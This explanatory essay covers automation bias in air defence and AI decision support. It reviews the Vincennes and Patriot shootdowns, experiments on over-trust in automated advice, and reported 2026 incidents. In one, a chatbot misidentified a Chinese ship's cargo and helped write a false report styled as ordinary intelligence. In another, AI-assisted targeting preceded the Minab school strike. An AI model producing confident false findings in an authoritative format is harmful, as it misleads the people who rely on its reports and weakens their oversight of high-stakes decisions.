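Both the Vincennes and the Tornado's attackers treated a lack of reply as a sign of hostility. How strong a sign it is depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Suppose hostile ones never do, and let m be the share of friendly ones that fail to reply. Then:

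odds of a hostile target after silence = odds before × (1 / m)

If the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1:100 before the query, hostile aircraft never reply, and only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 fails to reply, silence raises the odds to 10:1, a probability of 91%. If one friendly aircraft in ten fails to reply, silence raises the odds only to 1:10, or 9%. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The crews' procedures therefore gave too much weight to a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

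The Vincennes had a similar problem with its radio warnings. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the emergency frequency. The warnings were also too vague for a pilot to know which aircraft they were meant for.

The Navy kept this reasoning afterwards. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual, which warned sailors that transponder equipment might be faulty but still told them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if they had little time and had not received the correct reply.

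### Why neither rule works

Aegis and Patriot can both fire automatically, but Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy as preferring human judgement with Aegis and the Army as preferring automation with Patriot. The two approaches failed in different ways.

| | Flight 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer produced | Accurate measurements of a real aircraft | A wrong classification of a real aircraft | A missile that did not exist |
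| What people did | Reported a descent that the data did not show | Accepted the classification and fired | Gave an order without realising that it would fire a missile |
| Result of always trusting the computer | The airliner might have survived | The same loss | Probably the same loss |
| What might have prevented the loss | Reading the altitude from a console | A short delay, or data from other units | A separate command to fire |

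Always trusting the computer would have failed the Tornado's crew. It would not have given clear guidance on the Vincennes either, because the misleading Mode II reply also came from a machine and was probably a genuine reply from another aircraft. Always trusting people would have failed on the Vincennes, because the crew trusted that reply and overlooked the altitude, which contradicted their conclusion.

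Treating measurements and classifications differently would help. Flight 655's altitude was a measurement that anyone could check at several consoles. "Anti-radiation missile" was a classification that the Patriot computer derived from speed, path and a missing reply, so the crew needed to know how easily a friendly aircraft could meet the same criteria. But the distinction has limits, because interference corrupted the radar measurements themselves before the F/A-18 was lost.

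Air-defence crews also shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in Iran in 2020. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines both cases alongside Flight 655 and the Patriot losses.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers often automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but can automate only the parts they understand well enough to program. People are left with the rest, including unusual situations, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

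Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at these remaining jobs. Skills fade without practice. Someone who suddenly takes over a process must first work out what is happening, because they haven't been controlling it and don't know its recent history. People are also bad at watching a display on which almost nothing changes. If the computer makes decisions because it is faster and considers more information than a person can, the supervisor can't check each decision in time.

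Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. A newly automated system can also seem safer than it is, because its first supervisors learned their skills by doing the work by hand. Their successors will not have had that experience.

### Testing Bainbridge's argument on Patriot

The Patriot cases fit much of this argument. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews could also learn little from experience. By a rough calculation, about 60 batteries served for 30 days, or 1,800 battery-days, and made two wrongful engagements. At that rate, a single battery would have had to fight for about two and a half years to expect one.

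Crews therefore needed to practise such cases in training. The Ministry of Defence described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced training and crew experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War persuaded it that the automatic mode was reliable.

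Yet the evidence does not show that Patriot operators had lost skills they once had. Many had probably never acquired them, because their training consisted largely of rote drills. Bainbridge's argument also does not explain the broken transponder, the missing radio equipment or the overly broad criteria. British and American forces could have corrected these faults without making Patriot any less automatic. Operators' trust in the system was not simply a result of boredom, since instructors taught them to trust it.

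Hawley says he predicted these problems in a 1992 working paper, which he, Mares and Giammanco published in 2005 in *The Human Side of Automation*. He recalls an Army investigator telling him that it "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in the war. A prediction made 11 years in advance is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards, but the paper was published only after the accidents, and the praise comes from Hawley's own account. He also admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error will occur than how many or when.

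### Better evidence that skills fade

Aviation has clearer cases of lost skill. In June 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recover despite repeated stall warnings. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that automation had left pilots with too little practice for such emergencies. But many other alerts also made it hard to understand what was happening, and we can't tell from one crash how much each cause contributed.

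*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), a simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots with the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. This supports Bainbridge's concern about the skill a supervisor needs most, working out what is going on, but suggests that physical skills last longer than Bainbridge feared.

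Doctors may lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect bowel growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in about 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

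Regular manual practice is the obvious remedy, but Hawley warns that simulators may not prepare people for extreme situations. Simulators can reproduce only the failures their designers have thought of, as the operators at Three Mile Island discovered.

### What changed afterwards

Fogarty's recommendations for Aegis were mostly simple changes to what its operators saw and did. He proposed an option to show altitude on the large screens, and a way to make transponder queries follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested also displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To prepare crews for crowded skies, Fogarty wanted some target drones in live missile exercises to fly like airliners. Radio warnings would state the aircraft's transponder code so that its pilot could tell which aircraft was being warned.

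After the Tornado was lost, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and modifying Tornados so that any kind of transponder failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board wanted repairs to the transponder system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defence units, and more operator control over Patriot. The Army Research Laboratory made similar recommendations. *Not by widgets alone*, published in Armed Forces Journal, summarises Patriot's main human problem as a loss of effective control.

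More human control also has drawbacks. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The rule would have made it harder to shoot down ballistic missiles in time, but Iraq fired no more that needed intercepting. If it had applied from the start of the war, it might have saved both aircraft but also let some of the nine missiles through. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, in which people could not approve each launch quickly enough.

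The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more checks before launches, and began using incidents like those of 2003 to train crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training courses were not much longer than before and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

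## What experiments show about trust in automated advice

Accidents are poor evidence of how often people trust machines too much, because nobody counts the times an operator ignored bad advice and nothing happened. In an experiment, researchers know when the advice is wrong and can compare people who receive it with people who do the same task without it.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment comparing cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of the two. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half also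 had an automated aid that told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. In six of these, it gave no prompt when a response was needed. Students with the aid missed 41% of these six events (errors of omission), compared with 3% for students without it. In the other six, the aid recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 65% of the time (errors of commission).

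*Automation*, Skitka's report on this research for NASA, gives average scores that show the aid's overall effect. The last figure in the third row comes from subtraction.

| Type of event | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

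The aid improved the total score but caused mistakes that students without it hardly ever made. On average, a correct prompt gained 0.13 of a correct response and a failure lost 0.52. If the aid had failed on about one event in five and students had trusted it just as much, it would have done as much harm as good. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not in a missile warning centre.

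The students followed the aid even though they estimated that only about 82% of its instructions were correct. The true figure was 94%. Skitka suspected that they followed it because they had stopped checking the gauges, and tested this with written scenarios that stated the reliability of the computer and the gauges side by side. In these scenarios, the preference for the computer disappeared. Other researchers have since found that some people do look at the contradicting instrument, but discount it or fail to take it in.

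In one scenario, 61 students were in charge of a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. About two-thirds of their choices followed whichever source recommended a shutdown. This preference was stronger when a real fault could have released radioactivity. In a similar scenario about a car with possible engine trouble, the preference for acting disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous area. A missile warning carries both risks, since waiting and launching could each be disastrous.

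Professional pilots made errors of commission too. In a flight simulator, almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although none of the five other signs of fire was present. Afterwards they said that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing their decisions also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Several of the Vincennes crew similarly remembered a descent that never happened.

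### Why people miss rare targets

People also make more errors of omission when what they are looking for is rare, even without an automated aid. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

People miss extremely rare objects even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

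*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. Across these, the rarity of targets made people less willing to report one but had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from other objects. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

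Becoming less willing to report rare things is partly sensible. If p is the probability that a target is present, a person who wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes should report one when:

chance of this evidence with a target / chance of this evidence without one > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the evidence needs to favour a target by more than 1 to 1 when half the images contain one, and by more than 99 to 1 when only one in 100 does. But if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, as it might be for a bomb in a suitcase, the 99-to-1 requirement falls to 1 to 1. People go wrong when they adjust for how rare the target is but not for how harmful a miss would be.

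Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Missile warning crews get this kind of feedback, because every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false.

People miss some targets because they respond too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants correct the answer they had just given. When targets appeared in 2% of images, these participants missed 10% of the targets, while the others missed 31%. Allowing corrections suits a baggage screener, who can reverse the conveyor belt, better than an officer who has only a few minutes to decide whether a missile is coming.

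A computer that highlights suspicious areas helps people find rare cancers when it is accurate. But Patterson and Kunar (2024) explain in *The message matters* that both misses and false alarms increase when the computer is wrong.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their experiment as the first direct test of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had attended university.

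Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, each with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing.

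The main comparison uses only AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

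The last row is higher because the percentages above it are shares of all the trials, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The AI was wrong in roughly half the trials, and dividing the same 20 and 143 errors by that half gives about 7.8% and 18.0%. The published estimates come from a statistical model of 870 trials with wrong advice, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They are the better guide to what happens when an AI makes a mistake.

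The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count every failure to switch as algorithm aversion, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. If it does, the true rate of algorithm aversion was much lower than 44% or 45%, and a difference between the two groups could have gone undetected.

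Civilians also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about the same as guessing, while cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, but practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in the statistical model, so skill at the task may not explain the difference between the groups.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group, so part of what looks like trust in machines may be trust in advice generally.

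The experiment can't establish that military education made the cadets more careful. The groups took part three years apart, and many people gained experience with AI in between. The cadets were all at an American academy, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

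### A simulated nuclear crisis

In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people were put in a position like Petrov's, except that they had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons rather than whether to report an alarm. Each participant faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

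Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a military AI. In the fifth crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

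These percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. With groups this small, the reliable AI could plausibly have raised the share who launched by between about 5 and 41 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise.

The thesis had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, and participants might have trusted any adviser with a perfect record, as the West Point results suggest. Even so, four correct assessments were weak evidence that the AI was reliable, since an adviser who is right 80% of the time would get four in a row right 41% of the time. The participants who launched also acted on a warning that gave a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming.

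### Doctors and wrong advice

Medicine offers larger experiments with trained professionals. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

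| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The gap between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because it also includes any benefit from correct advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, but radiologists might trust a more accurate product more and be less likely to notice its rare mistakes.

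Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes an older trial with clinicians from 13 American states that also measured their accuracy without AI. Compared with that baseline, an accurate AI raised accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Stein also reports that in controlled studies, clinicians who gave a correct answer before consulting a computer changed it to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

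Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. This may be because of algorithm aversion, or because the physicians did not know how to get useful answers from the model. The 2026 study itself tested AI suggestions during live simulated consultations and found signs of over-reliance.

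A trial with real patients gives a more reassuring result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's report on the patient. A computer program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They concluded that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not deliberately give doctors wrong reports, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have noticed a serious mistake.

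### Practising with failures

In the nuclear thesis, seeing one earlier failure brought launches back to roughly the level of the group without AI. Stein's review of aviation research similarly finds that exposing people to deliberate failures works better than only warning them that failures can happen. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that also supports this kind of practice. It found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

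The thesis tested only a false warning, so a participant who had stopped believing the AI altogether would have done as well as one who had learned to judge it. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow the practice failure with both true and false warnings and see whether people still accepted the true ones. How often the AI fails in training also matters. The AI in the thesis failed in one of four practice crises, and officers who trained with such a system might become too suspicious of one that fails once in 1,000 warnings.

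Explaining automation bias to people helps somewhat. In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka found that students who had learned about it followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every prompt made no reliable difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the prompts. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

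Test targets may do more to reduce omissions. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. Adding 50 test images, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images without causing more false alarms. Scattering the test images through the task worked as well as presenting them together.

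The benefit depended on how closely the test targets resembled the real ones. In further experiments with two kinds of target, students improved most at finding the kind that appeared more often in the tests. Practising only with massive attacks might therefore do little to prepare a warning centre's officers for a small or unfamiliar one.

Airports in many countries insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. Doing the same on a live missile warning display would be reckless, since test data on NORAD's live displays caused the false alarm of November 1979. Warning crews would have to practise on separate equipment, where they would know that no real attack could appear.

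### Judging before seeing the advice

People's agreement with a machine is more informative when they record their own judgement before seeing its answer. Suppose friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common. An AI that is right 90% of the time identifies an aircraft as hostile, and an officer who is right 80% of the time then gives the same answer.

| How the officer reached the answer | Odds that the aircraft is hostile | Probability |
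|---|---|---|
| Judged independently | 36:1 | 97% |
| Copied the AI half the time | 13.5:1 | 93% |
| Always copied the AI | 9:1 | 90% |

An officer who always copies the AI adds no information, just as NORAD's matching displays added none in 1979. The calculation assumes that an officer who judges independently does not tend to make the same mistakes as the AI.

The experiments give only indirect evidence that judging first also makes people resist bad advice. Kahn and colleagues' participants gave an answer before seeing any advice and seldom switched to a wrong one, but their task differed from that of the radiologists who did so badly with wrong suggestions. A fair test would randomly assign people to judge before or after seeing the same advice. Committing to an answer could also make people too stubborn to accept a correction. Judging first takes time, which is easier to find when preparing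 an intelligence report than during a missile alert.

### Explanations and second opinions

Explanations have been a disappointing safeguard against wrong advice. In the trial from 13 states, biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, which was not a significant improvement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, says that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation generated by the same system as the advice is not independent evidence, and neither was the reliability rating that Oko gave its own warning in 1983.

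The same review finds that people defer to an AI more when its advice is harder to check. Designers could therefore put the underlying measurements beside the recommendation, as Skitka's written scenarios did. This might have helped on the Vincennes, where the large screens did not show altitude. But participants in those scenarios also knew exactly how reliable each source was, which officers rarely do.

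Adding a second person did not significantly reduce either kind of error when Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Overall, crews missed about 31% of the events for which the aid gave no prompt. If each member of a pair had missed 31% independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a dedicated checker, because the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. It suggests that a second person needs a separate task of checking the evidence, rather than a general responsibility to watch the same screen.

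Feeling personally responsible may help people use automation more carefully, but that feeling is hard to impose. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their use of automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. The first finding may simply reflect that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

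### From surveys to real crises

A wrong answer in the survey experiments would not have killed anyone. In a real crisis, people might check more carefully because of the stakes, or less carefully because they were frightened, busy and short of time. Real officers would also have months or years of experience with a system, which could make them more trusting or better at recognising its faults. They would work in teams and follow procedures, and a president would hear from advisers as well as a computer.

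What people say they would do is a particularly weak guide to how they will act. Even after shutting down a working engine because of a single message, the pilots said that such a message would not be enough to justify a shutdown. A simulator that reproduces the workload and equipment therefore provides better evidence than a questionnaire, although participants still know that no lives are at risk.

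Surveys are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often disasters would happen. The thesis gives some reason to expect that a long run of good advice makes people less likely to question a bad warning, but it does not imply that 31% of presidents would launch. Such small experiments also cannot measure very low error rates. If trained officers wrongly accepted one false warning in 1,000, a test that gave each of 113 officers one false warning would have an 89% chance of recording no errors. Researchers would need to present about 3,000 false warnings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

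## The AI-assisted report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

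Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Unlike participants in most of the experiments on automated advice, the people preparing to board the ship apparently did not know that they were getting advice from a machine, because they had received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report.

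### From a cargo list to a boarding party

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, had intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. The analyst had AI write this up as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.

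All of this comes from anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passages where CNN attributes the main claims.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
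| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | Unknown |
| What prompted officials to check the report | Unknown |

Some retellings make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ynet attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, and *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) attributes the remark about nearly starting a war to CNN's "sources" in the plural. The four sources may also not be independent, since several could have learned about the incident from the same internal account.

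The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement. Boarding the ship could have led to a clash, but China would have had to decide how to respond, and both governments would have had chances to stop the fighting from spreading. The evidence better supports calling the incident a dangerous near miss than a near war.

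It would help to know why officials checked the report. If the military always examines the underlying intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a planned safeguard worked, though very late. If officials checked only because one officer was curious, the same mistake could easily get through next time.

### What the chatbot may have got wrong

The public accounts do not establish what caused the error. Commentators called it a hallucination, the usual term for false information that a language model presents as fact, and the chatbot may have invented the components. But it may also have misread a real entry in the manifest, because many goods, including some vacuum pumps and high-strength steels, can be used in either an ordinary factory or a uranium enrichment plant. One of the intercepts may also have been misleading.

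These errors require different checks. An analyst could catch an invented item by looking for it in the manifest, but a misread item would be listed there, so catching that mistake would take someone who knew what the equipment was for.

Combining the sources in one program also meant that a single error could affect how both the manifest and the intercepts were interpreted. If the chatbot misread the manifest and then interpreted a vague intercept to fit, both pieces of evidence contained the same error. A reader might still have thought that they independently pointed to nuclear components, much as a satellite and a radar can independently indicate a missile.

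Suppose the odds that a suspicious ship is carrying such components are 1:1,000, and that each source is 50 times as likely to suggest them when they are aboard as when they are not. Two independent sources would raise the odds to 2.5:1, a probability of about 71%. If the chatbot's reading of the second source merely followed its reading of the first, the odds would rise only to 1:20, or about 5%, yet the report could look the same.

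### How the format hid weak evidence

Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials learned that AI had helped write it only when they investigated, so the analysis evidently did not make AI's role clear.

American intelligence agencies have rules meant to expose weak evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, revised in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate information from their own judgements. Readers should be able to tell whether a claim comes from a document, an intercept or an analyst's inference. But a chatbot can write in the same style, including careful statements of confidence, even if nobody has assessed the sources.

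The format of a formal report used to be some evidence of quality because producing it took work. Suppose half of all draft assessments are sound. If writing a formal report requires a day with the sources, perhaps 90% of sound drafts but only 10% of unsound ones become finished reports. A reader can then be 90% confident in a finished report. If software can format any draft in a minute, and 90% of both kinds become finished reports, the reader should be only 50% confident. The format has become uninformative in the same way as the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which went out whether or not the relief valve had closed.

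Labelling reports as AI-assisted would help at first, but the label would become less useful as more analysts used AI. Readers would learn more if each important claim had a link to the exact line of the manifest or intercept that supports it, along with the name of the person who checked the claim against it. Someone would still have to open the links, because a chatbot can cite a source that does not support its claim.

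### Readers who assume that someone has checked

Circulating a report widely gives more people the chance to find errors, but each reader may assume that the analyst, a supervisor or an earlier reader has already checked it. Suppose five officers read a false report, and each independently has a 30% chance of going back to the sources and finding the error. At least one of them will find it 83% of the time. If each officer's chance falls to 5% because they trust the others to have checked, at least one will find it only 23% of the time.

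Reports that share a source can also seem to confirm one another. If a second headquarters had summarised the analyst's report in its own briefing, a commander who received both might have counted them as two sources. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it is the same mistake as treating NORAD's matching displays in 1979 as independent evidence. There is no public evidence that this happened here, but the report's wide circulation made it possible.

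People were involved at every stage. An analyst chose what to ask the chatbot and decided to circulate its answer, and commanders decided to act on it. The chatbot was a decision-support system and could not order a boarding. Its influence came from people's trust in the report, so requiring a person to approve the operation would not have been enough to catch the error.

### Bad intelligence before AI

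Analysts made similar mistakes long before they had chatbots, including one about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the same region. In July 1993 the United States accused a container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched its cargo in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals.

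The Yinhe case supports the view that the main failure in 2026 was poor intelligence work. An analyst who accepted a chatbot's answer without checking it might also have accepted a rumour from a colleague. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Feng that preventing disaster requires the traditional discipline of checking information against several sources.

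But AI can still make poor work more dangerous. Ynet's *ה-AI טעה בזיהוי* (2026), a Hebrew version of the story, quotes a remark that AI lets you reach a bad idea faster. The dispute over the Yinhe lasted more than a month, which gave diplomats time to arrange an inspection. A report that takes minutes to write can reach commanders before anyone who doubts it has time to investigate.

The number of reports matters as well. Suppose an office writes ten reports a day and 2% contain a serious error, which is one bad report every five days. If AI let it write 100 a day and halved the error rate, the office would produce one bad report every day. A reviewer with eight hours could spend 48 minutes on each of ten reports, but less than five on each of 100. The average report would be better, but the military would receive more false ones and have less time to catch them.

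The Pentagon was encouraging faster adoption of AI when the incident happened. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military "AI-first" and promised to remove bureaucratic barriers. Schuler notes that the Pentagon also kept principles requiring its AI systems to be traceable and reliable. But CNN reported that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies used different systems and safety procedures, and had no single standard for verifying AI output. An analyst could therefore be subject to a general principle of reliability but have no specific instruction to check a chatbot's answer against the manifest.

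### The strike on a school in Minab

A deadlier error had happened on the first day of the same war, 28 February 2026, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites a reported death toll of at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. If those figures are right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible.

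The military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that combines data from many sources and helps officers choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

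Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This could be true even if Maven contributed to the strike, because software can work as designed, correctly display an old record, and still lead an officer to attack a building whose use has changed. Maven also reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

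The two incidents seem to have involved different kinds of error.

| | Chinese ship | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Reported error | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | The military relied on outdated information about the site |
| AI's reported role | Interpreted the intelligence and helped write the report | Helped officers choose targets; its part in this strike is disputed |
| Reported warning | None known before the final check | A note that the site was a school |
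| Outcome | Officials stopped the operation | At least 175 reported deaths |

Checking the underlying intelligence exposed the mistake about the ship. At Minab, the same check might have reinforced the mistake, because that information was out of date. Officers would have needed to look at newer evidence, such as a recent image of the site, or pay attention to the note.

Even a low rate of change makes old records dangerous when there are many targets. If 1% of sites change their use each year, about 10% of ten-year-old records will be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). A list of 1,000 targets taken from such records would include about 96 sites whose use had changed. If the records were only a year old, it would include about ten. A targeting system could therefore show when someone last verified each site and require a new check if the record was too old.

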